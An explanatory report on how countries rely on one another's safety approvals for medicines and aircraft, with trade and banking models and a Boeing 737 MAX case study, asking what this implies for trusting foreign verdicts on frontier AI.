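# Who bears the harm when a safety approval is wrong: drugs, aircraft and frontier AI

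## What does it mean to accept another country's safety approval?

A safety approval is a government regulator's decision that a product is safe enough for people to use. Makers of medicines and aircraft sell to many countries, and each buying country has to decide how much of a foreign regulator's checking to repeat, which is often very little. The country whose regulator made the original decision is the approving state, and a country that accepts that decision instead of making its own full assessment is a relying state.

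The usual reasons for relying on another country's safety approval are practical, and they don't establish whether that approval deserves trust. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), in *Recognised Countries and International Agreements* (2022), cites fewer duplicate inspections and tests and shorter waits for approval. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its 2021 guidance for medicines regulators, adds that an agency that relies on foreign assessments can assign its staff to work no other country will do for it, such as watching for side effects among its own patients.

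### How a safety verdict can be wrong

When a regulator calls a product safe, it means safe enough. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation and found much the same procedure in all four: a government agency decides how much risk is acceptable given the benefits, the company has to show that its product stays within that limit, and inspectors come back to check. The limit is sometimes a number, as when an American nuclear operator must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year of operation. An approval also applies only under certain conditions. A medicine that keeps well in a cool country may spoil in a hot one, so WHO advises regulators to check whether a foreign assessment fits the local climate, the other illnesses common among their patients and the other medicines those patients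 take.

When a regulator approves a product that it should have refused or restricted, the people the product injures bear the harm. A regulator can also make a mistake by refusing or delaying a safe product, which leaves patients without a treatment or airlines flying older aircraft. Demanding more evidence makes mistaken approvals less likely, but it also keeps more good products off the market for longer.

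Outsiders may find it hard to tell which of these errors a regulator has made. Between 2018 and 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified four models of Gulfstream business jet, but Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, held off certifying them. In The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026), John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said Transport Canada was worried that the fuel systems could freeze in extreme cold. He said the FAA had granted an exemption under its fuel-icing rule so that Gulfstream could certify the jets first and deal with icing later. The FAA approved the jets too early if the danger was serious, but if it was remote, Transport Canada kept good aircraft from Canadian buyers for years.

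President Trump gave another explanation, that Canada was protecting Gulfstream's Montreal competitor, Bombardier. Gradek disputes this, but a country asked to accept another's approval can have reasons other than safety to refuse. In January 2026 Trump announced plans to decertify all Canadian-made aircraft and put a 50 per cent tariff on them. Transport Canada approved all four Gulfstream models the next month, and Canada's transport minister disputed suggestions that the pressure had influenced the decision. Because the approval followed these threats, an outsider can learn little about the fuel systems from the approval alone.

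### Which state does what

Countries divide responsibility for aircraft safety in a settled way. The state of design, which has authority over the company responsible for an aircraft's design, issues the type certificate approving the whole model and continues to supervise that model in service. The state of manufacture oversees the factory. The state of registry, where an individual aircraft is registered, issues that aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. For a Boeing jet registered in Australia, the United States is the state of design and Australia is the state of registry. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in *What are the basic considerations for this policy?* that the state of registry relies "to a large extent" on the state of design's oversight.

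Countries also accept each other's approvals under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, South Africa's paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), quotes Article 33 of the treaty. Under that article, countries must recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country where an aircraft is registered, provided that the requirements behind it meet or exceed the international minimum. A foreign airliner can therefore bring passengers into a country whose own regulator never examined the design.

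For medicines, no country has quite the same role as an aircraft's state of design. Each country's regulator decides whether to authorise a product for sale there. The regulator in the country of manufacture inspects the plant and can vouch for the product to foreign buyers, and WHO has run a certification scheme for this purpose since 1969. South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, sets out in *Documents required* the two assurances that a certificate gives an importing country: the exporting country has authorised the product for its own market, and the plant is inspected at suitable intervals and meets WHO's manufacturing standards.

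The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues more than 8,500 export certificates a year to foreign governments, according to its *Human Drug Export Resources for Foreign Governments*. WHO lists Benin, Bolivia, Cameroon, Cuba and Haiti among the countries that use WHO certificates in place of some or all of their own review. WHO holds that a regulator relying on a foreign agency's approval is still responsible and accountable for its own decision, and so cannot shift the blame for a bad medicine to that agency.

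### Recognition, second review and informal reliance

Countries that rely on foreign approvals differ in how much checking they still do themselves. Recognition means treating the foreign approval as sufficient, wholly or for most purposes, and it is mutual when both countries do so. Australia comes close to full recognition for aircraft. CASA's *Type Acceptance Certificates for Imported Aircraft* (2009) describes a procedure, dating from 1990, under which Australia automatically accepts type certificates from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, France, Germany, the Netherlands and EASA. Only CASA's director can refuse a design, and only on reasonable safety grounds after consulting the applicant, the manufacturer and the foreign regulator. CASA's current guidance, *Type acceptance certificate*, still includes this route. The European Union has gone further with medicines.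 WHO's draft *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020) recounts that EU members began recognising one another's marketing authorisations under a common procedure in 1995. When the EU assesses a medicine centrally, the decision binds every member state.

In a second review, which aviation regulators call validation, the relying state checks the foreign approval itself before letting the product in, as Canada did with the Gulfstream jets. Despite its name, the *International Recognition Procedure*, which the British medicines regulator (MHRA) has run since January 2024, is a faster version of a second review. A company that already holds an approval from a listed regulator, such as the FDA or its counterparts in Japan, Switzerland and Singapore, sends the MHRA that regulator's assessment reports. The MHRA then makes a targeted assessment in 60 days,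 or in 110 for harder cases, such as a medicine containing the first active substance of its class. It can reject the application if it finds the evidence too weak. If major objections are still open at day 110, the MHRA returns the application to the ordinary 210-day timetable.

Informal reliance is looser than either. The relying state gives the foreign verdict a great deal of weight but has no duty to follow it and no fixed procedure for checking it. Several southern African countries assess medicines jointly through a scheme called ZAZIBONA, but each government makes its own decision, taking the scheme's recommendations into account. In aviation, an official second review can amount to informal reliance, with little independent checking. Gradek told The Canadian Press that Canada used to "rubber-stamp" American aircraft once the FAA had certified them, including the Boeing 737 MAX, and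 that it began to look much harder after the crashes of 2018 and 2019.

Two regulators may use several of these arrangements at once. Under FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, each agency accepts the other's approval of minor design changes and most repairs without issuing its own. For some other items, the importing agency issues its own document but does no technical work. It does a technical examination only in the remaining cases, and set criteria determine how involved it gets. Both agencies want to reduce this work over time, and they record the hours they spend on it to measure the reduction. They also audit a sample of each other's approvals, but they have agreed not to use the results to reopen an old certificate unless they find an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

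The FAA and EASA accept each other's approvals on the basis of "mutual confidence" in their technical competence, and they agree to tell each other about significant changes, including changes in the tasks they delegate to outside organisations. CASA's automatic acceptance does not apply if a recognised country issued its certificate solely because another country had done so, and the MHRA rejects foreign assessments that themselves rely on another regulator's assessment. Without these rules, an approval could pass through several countries and look better supported at each step, even though only one regulator had examined the product.

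### What counts as a verdict on an AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No internationally recognised safety certificate exists for them. In late 2026, anyone judging whether a frontier model is safe has to combine test results, the developer's own risk assessment and, in some countries, a government review.

Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp and has worked with the EU and British governments, described one testing method to Axios in *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. Researchers start with historical data on a threat such as biological weapons, measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could do, and judge whether that addition creates a risk to society at large. The developer considers such results in its risk assessment when deciding whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A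 government may examine the developer's evidence or run its own tests, as the UK does with American models.

Governments disagree about how much outside checking a safety verdict needs. In July 2026, Axios reported that the EU emphasized several independent verifications beyond the company's own, while the United States relied mainly on internal or industry standards and the Trump administration faced an August 1 deadline for a voluntary framework. Behrens and Özcan, writing before the 2026 rules, found that AI companies largely governed themselves. Developers watched for loosely defined warning signs and might then take loosely defined precautions, but no standing outside body made sure that they did. Some of that has changed, but frontier developers still mostly lack a numerical standard set in advance by government, like the one American nuclear operators have.

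Accepting another country's safety verdict is harder to define for AI than for medicines. A medicines regulator that relies on another's assessment first confirms that the product is the same, including its composition, strength and manufacturing process. AI developers can change a model or its safeguards after the tests, and no international procedure requires them to show a relying country that the model on sale is the one the testers examined. In practice, a country accepts a foreign AI verdict when it lets people use a model on the basis of checks made elsewhere, and many countries will do so without a formal decision. A government can also give its verdict before any sale, when it allows a company to continue developing a system or using it internally, and at that stage other countries have no product to admit or refuse.

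### Who bears the harm

Suppose a town's safety inspector approves a faulty electric heater and ten houses burn down because of it. Six are in the inspector's own town. Three are in a second town, where the council let shops sell the heater because the first town had approved it. The last is in a third town, which had banned the heater, but the fire spread from a house just across the boundary.

The approving town's exposure is its share of the harm, here six houses out of ten, or 60 per cent. The three houses lost in the second town are exported harm, meaning harm to people in a place that chose to admit the product. "Chose" refers to the council's decision, since the families who lost their homes may have had no say in it. A second review could have saved those three houses. The house lost in the third town is spillover harm, because that town had refused the product and was harmed anyway.

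Because exposure is a share, it can be small even when the approving town suffers badly. If the heater had also been sold in a hundred other towns and burned 600 houses there, the first town would still have lost its six houses, but its exposure would have fallen to about 1 per cent.

One argument for accepting foreign approvals of medicines and aircraft is that a regulator who approves something dangerous harms its own citizens and airlines first. This argument is harder to apply to frontier AI. Behrens and Özcan note that frontier AI accidents can have effects across national borders, and the worst of them could reach people in countries that never approved or admitted the system. If much of the harm from a mistake could fall on people elsewhere who had no way to refuse the system, does the risk of harm at home still give a country good reason to trust another state's safety approval, and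 if not, what else could?

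## Why would a regulator's own exposure make its verdict trustworthy?

A country that accepts foreign safety approvals leaves decisions about its people's safety to officials who do not answer to those people. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a forum of American and European consumer organisations, objects to recognition because it could shift these decisions from agencies at least partly accountable to their own citizens to foreign agencies and private bodies that are less accountable to them.

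The exposure argument answers that objection. Even if a foreign regulator owes the relying state's citizens nothing, they still benefit because the regulator is protecting its own public from the same product.

### The argument and the approval rule

The argument assumes that a regulator answers to its own public. The US National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) describes a medicines regulator as responsible for protecting the health of its own people, whether or not it uses another agency's work. The argument also assumes that a lax verdict harms that public, because people in the approving state use the product too. The regulator therefore has a reason to examine the product carefully, which also benefits foreigners who use it.

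Any of these steps can fail. A regulator may listen more to the industry than to the public. A company may make a product only for export, so nobody in the approving state uses it. A regulator can also be very careful by its own public's standards and still accept a risk that another public would refuse. Geng (2019), in *International Agreements on Product Standards Under Consumption Externalities*, modelled countries that differ in how much they mind a product's effects on bystanders. The further apart their preferences were, the worse recognition tended to perform compared with letting each importing country set one standard for everything sold in its market.

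*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes an older division of labour in trade, in which the exporting country regulated how its factories made a product and the importing country regulated the features its own consumers would encounter. Each state mostly decided about harm to its own people, so countries did not need to argue that a foreign regulator's own exposure made its verdict trustworthy. Under mutual recognition, the exporting country also decides about the product's features, so the importing country's consumers need another reason to expect protection.

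The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/515* (2019) covers goods, or features of goods, for which the EU has no common rules. A company can sell such goods throughout the EU under one member state's rules, but only if the goods comply with those rules and are available to end users in that state. In principle, then, a member state cannot approve a product solely for use in other member states.

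A simple rule shows how much work exposure does. Call a state self-interested if it counts the gains and losses of its own people and companies and ignores everyone else's. Such a state approves a product when

its own benefit > (probability of harm) × (total harm) × (its exposure).

Suppose a product would bring the approving state $10 million in benefits and the rest of the world $5 million, but has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so the world would be better off without the product. If the approving state's exposure is 60 per cent, it expects to bear $12 million of harm, which is more than it gains, and it refuses the product. If its exposure is 40 per cent, it expects to bear $8 million and approves the product, even if its regulator has estimated the danger perfectly.

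Exporting a product such as a faulty heater brings more profit to the approving state without increasing the harm at home, because the extra harm happens abroad. A state can therefore have good reason to approve a product that it would refuse if the company sold it only at home. When the possible harm is catastrophic, even a small share of it falling on the approving state may outweigh the profits.

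### Costinot's model of recognition

Costinot (2008), in *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards*, analyzed what self-interested governments would do in a similar setting. He assumed two identical countries with one firm each, and both firms sell the same good in both countries. A dirty version of the good costs nothing to make, while a clean version costs c per unit. Each dirty unit does harm θ to the public of the country where the firm sells it.

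One person's purchase has almost no effect on total pollution, so buyers will pay no more for the clean version of a product, and firms make the dirty one unless a government forbids it. The pollution is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide to cause it. Costinot expects the same results where buyers cannot tell the two versions apart. Patients and airline passengers are usually in that position.

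Costinot measured everything relative to the most any buyer would pay for a unit, which he set at 1. If c is 0.1, the clean version costs an extra tenth of that amount. Each firm chooses how much to sell in each country, and the price falls as total sales rise. Each government adds up its consumers' gains and its own firm's profits in both countries, then subtracts the harm at home. It ignores the foreign firm's profits and the harm to the foreign public.

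The level of harm at which governments require the clean version depends on who decides:

| Who sets the standard | Governments require the clean version when θ exceeds | If c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The importing state, for everything on its market | θN = c − c²/2 | 0.095 |
| Both states together, for their joint benefit | θ* = (2/3)c(2 − c) | 0.127 |
| Each state for its own firm, under mutual recognition | θM = c(20 − 3c) / (6(1 + c)) | 0.298 |

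These formulas follow from Costinot's equations. If both firms sell the dirty version in a country, consumers there gain 2/9, the country's own firm earns 1/9 from those sales, and the harm is 2θ/3. If both sell the clean version, consumers' gains and the firm's profit total (1 − c)²/3. An importing state is indifferent between the two versions when 1/3 − 2θ/3 = (1 − c)²/3, and solving for θ gives θN.

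Governments acting jointly would also count the foreign firm's profit, which is another 1/9 if the good is dirty and (1 − c)²/9 if it is clean. Since the foreign firm also earns more from the dirty version, they would require the clean one only above a higher level of harm, θ*. An importing state that decides alone is therefore somewhat too strict. With c at 0.1, it bans dirty products with θ between 0.095 and 0.127, even though the two countries together would be better off allowing them.

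Mutual recognition produces a larger error in the opposite direction. Each state sets the standard for its own firm's home sales and exports, and the other state has to admit the product. Neither state requires the clean version of products with θ between 0.127 and 0.298, even though these products do enough harm that both states would be better off requiring it.

Suppose a product has θ at 0.2 and the foreign firm sells the clean version. If the home government lets its own firm sell the dirty version, that firm's costs fall and it takes sales from its competitor in both countries. Its total profit rises by about 0.09, and home consumers gain about 0.02 from lower prices. The harm at home is about 0.07, so the home country gains overall and the government allows the dirty version. The foreign public suffers another 0.07 of harm, which the home government doesn't count.

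The foreign government has the same incentive, so both firms sell the dirty version and each country gets a total welfare of 0.31. If both governments required the clean version, each country would get 0.36. Neither will require it alone, because a country whose firm sells the clean version while the other sells the dirty one gets only 0.27. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off.

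At higher levels of harm, exposure does protect foreigners. Once θ passes 0.298, a state no longer wants to be the only one selling the dirty version, and above roughly 0.34 it requires the clean version whatever the other state does. Between those figures, each state requires it only if the other does too, and Costinot assumes that the two coordinate. He also finds that recognition does better than no standards.

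In this example, the approving state's firm sells as many dirty units at home as abroad, so the state is exposed to 50 per cent of the harm from that firm's product. It still approves products that do more harm than good overall. A state that relies on another's approval can expect the approving state's exposure to keep out the most harmful products but let some moderately harmful ones through.

Costinot says that this result depends partly on how firms compete. The result requires a government to be willing to sacrifice some of its consumers' interests to win profits for its firm, and under some kinds of competition it would gain nothing by doing so. Even then, the problem returns if politicians care enough about firms' profits for their own sake. He also expects a rich country to fare worse under recognition if its partner is poorer and less willing to pay for clean products. The figures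 for c = 0.1 illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the problem is for any actual product.

Leaving the decision to importing states has a drawback too, because they can favor their own firms. Costinot finds that without an agreement, each government would demand the clean version from the foreign firm while letting its own firm sell the dirty one. It would do so even if the dirty version were harmless, to shift profits to its own firm. President Trump accused Canada of something similar over the Gulfstream jets. The World Trade Organization relies mainly on national treatment, a rule that requires an importing state to hold foreign and domestic goods to the same standard. Costinot prefers that rule to recognition where countries trade many goods that do a lot of harm to bystanders.

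### When recognition can be efficient

*The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) reached a result more favourable to recognition by assuming that a product affects only the person who buys it. In its model, consumers in two countries want different things from the same product. Each firm can design one version for each country, but making the versions more different requires more spending on design.

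Buyers in this model know what they are getting, and a firm that sells them something unsuitable loses sales. The designs that earn firms the most money are therefore also the best for the world as a whole. Under recognition, each government wants its own firms to do well, so it lets them use those designs. The outcome is efficient as long as each government may set at least two standards, so that its firms can use one design at home and another for export.

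This is less reassuring for safety approvals than it sounds, because it relies on buyers to do the regulator's job. Grossman and colleagues point out that firms would choose the same designs without regulation. But governments examine medicines and aircraft largely because patients and passengers cannot judge the dangers themselves.

When a product also affects people other than its buyer, recognition stops being efficient in this model too. Drivers, for example, also care about the safety of other people's cars. A government can then help its firms by setting a slightly laxer standard for exports. More firms set up in its territory, which benefits its own consumers, while consumers abroad bear all the harm from the laxer standard. Grossman and colleagues suggest that countries negotiate standards directly for products that could seriously harm others and use recognition for the rest, except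 where a country can prove such harm.

Their efficient arrangement also conflicts with the exposure argument, because it lets a government approve an export version that nobody in its own country uses. Exposure offers no protection against faults in such a version. Grossman and colleagues count the EU's requirement that goods be on the home market as a possible source of inefficiency, since firms may have to offer their export versions at home just to qualify. Someone relying on exposure would see it as a safeguard. The safeguard is weak, because a label can be enough to show that a product is on the home market, and the company doesn't have to prove that anyone there has bought it.

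In both models the harm happens in the country where the firm sells the product. Grossman and colleagues chose this deliberately, reasoning that harm that crosses borders obviously calls for international cooperation. Costinot discusses cross-border harm briefly, without modelling it. He suggests that a government setting a standard for its firm's exports would partly account for pollution that drifted back from abroad, which would make recognition somewhat less lax. But the governments would still consider only their own interests.

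So the models cover exported harm, including harm to people in a country that had agreed in advance to admit whatever its partner approved. In either model, an importing state could protect its people by taking back control of its own standards. Neither model covers spillover harm, which a state cannot prevent that way.

### Do regulators behave this way?

Bank supervision offers a direct test, because supervisors often judge banks whose depositors, borrowers and shareholders are partly foreign. Europe also uses recognition in banking, so a bank licensed in one EU country can open branches in the others, and the home country's supervisor remains responsible for them.

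Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, considered a supervisor deciding whether to close a weak bank. If the bank stays open and recovers, its shareholders get most of the gain. If it fails, depositors lose money and the businesses that borrow from it suffer too. A supervisor who counts only domestic gains and losses will therefore be more lenient if many of the depositors or borrowers are foreign, and stricter if many of the shareholders are foreign.

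In their numerical example, a supervisor closes a wholly domestic bank when its chance of failing rises above 5.4 per cent. If half the deposits belong to foreigners, the supervisor waits until the chance reaches 7.5 per cent. If half the shares belong to foreigners instead, the supervisor acts at 2.8 per cent.

The bias disappears if foreigners hold the same proportion of a bank's deposits, assets and shares, however large that proportion is. Low exposure alone therefore does not make a verdict lax. If a state receives a tenth of a product's benefits and bears a tenth of its harm, the benefits and harm it weighs shrink by the same factor, and it decides as it would if it counted everyone. The verdict becomes too lax when the state keeps a larger share of the benefits than of the harm. A state relying on the approval therefore needs to know the approving state's share of the benefits as well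 as its exposure to the harm.

Beck and colleagues tested this on 55 banks in 15 countries where authorities intervened between 2007 and 2009. To measure how far supervisors had let each bank deteriorate, they used the price of insurance against its default three days before the intervention, with a higher price indicating a weaker bank. Each additional percentage point of foreign ownership was associated with a price 0.84 to 0.98 per cent lower, while each additional point of foreign deposits or assets was associated with a price 0.78 to 1.3 per cent higher.

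That is what the model predicts, and the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for having studied only banks where authorities had intervened. The evidence is still modest. It comes from 55 banks in one crisis, and the pattern became statistically significant only after they controlled for other differences, such as bank size and partial state ownership.

Rivers provide similar evidence, because an upstream country can take the benefits of a project and leave much of the harm to countries downstream. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2015) studied the location of major dams around the world. Dams were more common in stretches of river some distance upstream of a foreign country, which suggests that governments gave less weight to harm across the border. The evidence on pollution is weaker. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001) found signs of the same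 behaviour, but its estimates were sensitive to how it controlled for differences between countries.

### Other reasons regulators take care

Exposure may have little to do with why a particular regulator is careful, and officials who set up recognition agreements seem to look for things other than exposure. The National Academies describe how medicines regulators build trust by studying each other's systems and working methods, often through a pilot scheme, before agreeing to rely on each other's decisions. Nicolaidis and Shaffer observe that recognition in practice always comes with conditions to assure the importing country that products are safe.

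Exposure was not enough to make European countries readily accept each other's medicines, even though each country approved them for its own patients. The European Community began harmonising its rules for approving medicines in the early 1960s, but Feick (2002) recounts in *Regulatory Europeanization, National Autonomy and Regulatory Effectiveness* that this did not lead to automatic recognition, and the EU had to introduce new procedures in 1995.

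Reputation is one alternative explanation. Many governments give weight to the FDA's approvals, so the agency could lose influence if a product it approved injures people anywhere. A regulator that cares about its reputation abroad has a reason to protect foreigners even when its own public is safe. This only works if people can trace the harm to the approval and other governments are willing to stop relying on the agency afterwards.

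Officials may also fear blame. When a dangerous medicine kills people, their families can name the product and the agency that approved it. People who die waiting for a good medicine are much harder to identify, so an official who wants to avoid blame has reason to lean towards refusal. This could make a regulator more cautious than its country's exposure would justify. But the legislators and journalists who can put pressure on officials are mostly domestic, and they may pay less attention to victims abroad.

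Professional norms could keep regulators careful regardless of who would be harmed. An engineer who has learned to test a fuel system a certain way may test it that way wherever the aircraft will fly. Contact with foreign colleagues may strengthen such habits, since other specialists will notice poor work. Majone (2000) proposed giving more power to independent European agencies that worked within networks of national regulators, to restore the credibility of European regulation.

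The law can also require care regardless of who would suffer. A statute can make an agency demand certain evidence before approving anything, and a treaty can extend a government's duties to people in other countries. Olmstead and Sigman found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing reduced the tendency to build dams upstream of other countries.

For most medicines and aircraft, all these explanations predict careful review, because the approving state's own people use the product, its regulator has a reputation to protect, and its staff follow professional standards. A relying state therefore can't tell from a good safety record which of these is responsible. It could learn more from a product that posed little danger at home, such as one made only for export. A regulator that was careful because its own people were exposed would examine that product less thoroughly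 than others, while one that followed professional norms would examine it just as thoroughly.

The bank study is useful here because exposure varied between banks. European supervisors had agreements to cooperate, and for some banks they met in joint committees, but they still seem to have waited longer when more of the losses would fall abroad. The study cannot show how much worse supervision would have been without this contact.

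### Wanting to be right and being able to be

A regulator with every reason to be careful may still not know enough to judge a product. In the example of the approval rule, the state had $10 million to gain from a product with a 1 in 100 chance of doing $2 billion of harm. Suppose all of this harm would fall on the approving state, but its regulator mistakenly puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. The regulator then expects only $2 million of harm, rather than $20 million, and approves the product despite the state's complete exposure.

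In Beck and colleagues' model, uncertainty about a bank's health doesn't change the level of risk at which a supervisor wants to close it, but it does lead the supervisor to close more sound banks and leave more failing ones open.

When a regulator fails, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked motive or competence. Iceland's supervisors intervened late in the country's failing banks, which had taken large deposits from abroad and belonged almost entirely to Icelanders. Beck and colleagues would expect a supervisor to be too lenient with such banks, because most of the gains from waiting would go to Icelanders and much of the loss to foreigners. They think that distorted incentives contributed to the delay but that the supervisors also lacked strength and competence. If so, greater exposure might have made the supervisors want to act sooner without making them able to do it well.

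The National Academies note that some medicines regulators can't afford to train or hire people with the skills to assess complex products or monitor their safety after approval. Their governments have good reason to want safe medicines, but they often rely on foreign agencies because they can't assess the products themselves.

EU law deals with competence separately from exposure. The EU has an accreditation system for organisations that test products, and a member state may not reject an accredited organisation's test report by questioning the organisation's competence. The state can still restrict the product for reasons of public interest, such as health, if it justifies the restriction and goes no further than necessary.

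## Who was harmed when an aircraft approval was wrong?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a fair test of the exposure argument because both American and foreign airlines flew it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone aboard both planes.

### What the FAA missed

The MAX was the fourth generation of a jet that the FAA first certified in 1967. It had larger engines than its predecessor and handled differently when its nose was high, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to bring the handling within FAA rules. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service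 Report* (2021) describes flight tests confirming that the aircraft needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules but could fly and land safely without it.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. In both crashes, this caused MCAS to push the nose down. The Lion Air jet's sensor had been wrongly calibrated during an earlier repair, while the Ethiopian jet's readings went wrong shortly after take-off. The FAA (2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that pilots could counter MCAS with an electric switch, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch. Each activation moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, and after several activations the pilots could no longer keep the nose up with the control column alone.

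Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes the test and reports that congressional investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

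After the second crash, the FAA invited nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU, to join it and NASA in examining how it had certified the flight controls. The resulting Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that some FAA staff knew about MCAS but didn't understand how it had changed. Boeing had designed it for certain high-speed turns and then extended it to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. Boeing did not update some certification documents to describe the extension, and it split the description of MCAS across several documents that went to separate groups within the FAA. It also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system.

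The reviewers believed that the FAA's specialists would probably have demanded further analysis if they had known the details. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

The FAA had also left much of the checking to Boeing. American law allows the agency to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and it initially delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself at first, then delegated those too. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's own certification unit had about 1,500 people.

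The rules for updating an old design made the problem harder to see because they required a fresh assessment only of the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous model, so the process gave nobody a reason to examine how they would interact with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed these rules.

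### Who died and who was at risk

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Jakarta with 189 people aboard. An airline executive told The Jakarta Post (2018) that only two, the Indian captain and an Italian passenger, were foreigners. By that account, 187 of the dead were Indonesian and none were American. An Indonesian diver also died while searching for the victims.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on its way from Addis Ababa to Nairobi with 157 people aboard, many of them travelling to a United Nations environment conference. The BBC's *Ethiopian Airlines* reports that the passengers came from 35 countries and that the dead included 32 Kenyans, 18 Canadians, nine Ethiopians and eight Americans.

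Eight of the 346 people killed on the two flights were American, or about 2 per cent. Counting by residence would raise the figure slightly, since the victims also included a law student at Georgetown University and an Indian doctor who worked in Tennessee. Indonesia and Ethiopia had both let their airlines fly the MAX, so in this report's terms the deaths were exported harm. But most of the passengers on the Ethiopian flight came from other countries, whose regulators had no say in Ethiopia's decision.

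The location of the fleet is a better guide than the death toll to who was at risk, and so to the FAA's incentives, because a regulator has to decide before anyone knows where an aircraft will crash. Quartz's *These are the airlines with the most Boeing 737 Max 8 jets* reports FAA figures from the day after the second crash, when 74 of the 387 aircraft worldwide, or 19 per cent, were registered in the United States. The largest operator was an American airline, Southwest, which had received 31 and ordered another 249.

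If every aircraft had been equally likely to crash, the chance that both crashes would involve foreign-registered aircraft would have been about 65 per cent, or (313/387)². The low number of American deaths is therefore consistent with substantial American exposure to the risk beforehand. The calculation is rough because it counts aircraft rather than passengers and ignores differences in maintenance and training.

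The harm from the MAX fell mainly outside the approving state, contrary to the claim that aviation errors fall mainly on that state. About four-fifths of the fleet was registered abroad, and almost all the dead were foreigners. The approving state's own public still faced a serious danger, because it bore about a fifth of the risk from a popular airliner.

In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a change to MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths. If US-registered aircraft accounted for 19 per cent of that harm, they would have about three of the crashes and 550 of the deaths.

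### Who lost money

The financial losses fell much more heavily on the United States. Boeing lost billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). By December 2019, Boeing had about 400 finished aircraft in storage. They were worth nearly $49 billion at the price Quartz gives, around $122 million each, although Boeing could still hope to deliver them later. It stopped making the MAX in January 2020 and restarted in May. American airlines could not carry passengers on their MAX aircraft for more than 20 months.

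Foreign airlines also lost money, but some expected Boeing to compensate them. *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World* (Palazzo and Whitley, 2019) reported that Norwegian Air Shuttle expected compensation for the revenue it was losing. Any such payment would move more of the cost to the United States.

These losses give some support to the exposure argument, since a country with a large aircraft manufacturer has a lot to lose from certifying a dangerous aircraft. But Boeing also had financial reasons to take risks while developing the MAX. One of its main goals was to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots, and describing MCAS as a significant new system could have jeopardized that goal. Boeing would lose billions only if an aircraft crashed, investigators traced the crash to the design and regulators grounded the fleet, so a company that thought a crash very unlikely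 would give those losses little weight.

### Why did the FAA get it wrong?

The United States had the incentives that Beck and colleagues' model associates with lax supervision. Boeing is an American company, so the country stood to gain much of the profit from the MAX while facing about a fifth of the physical danger. If FAA officials had counted only American gains and losses, they would have had reason to be too lenient.

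There is little to suggest that the FAA approved the MAX because it cared less about foreign lives. It approved the same design for Southwest, American and United as for Lion Air. After the first crash, it let American airlines keep flying the MAX even though its own analysts had estimated the danger. Even if the agency had cared only about American lives, it would still have wanted to know whether MCAS was safe.

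The victims' nationality may have mattered indirectly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA officials focused on the Lion Air pilots' mistakes and, in February 2019, described the crash to two senior members of Congress as a "one-off". If those officials believed American pilots would have coped, they may have thought the danger to American passengers was lower than the fleet figures suggest. This is only a guess. They had some reason to believe pilots could manage the fault, because a different crew had encountered it on the same aircraft the day before the crash, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely.

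The FAA's December estimate shows how a regulator could make this mistake without being indifferent to foreigners. The analysts assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation. Their result worked out to an average of one crash every two years, and the FAA expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019. At that average rate, the chance of another crash before the fix was about one in four. The estimate implied an even lower chance, because the fleet was less than a tenth of its expected eventual size. Officials who trusted these figures could have thought it reasonable to wait a few months.

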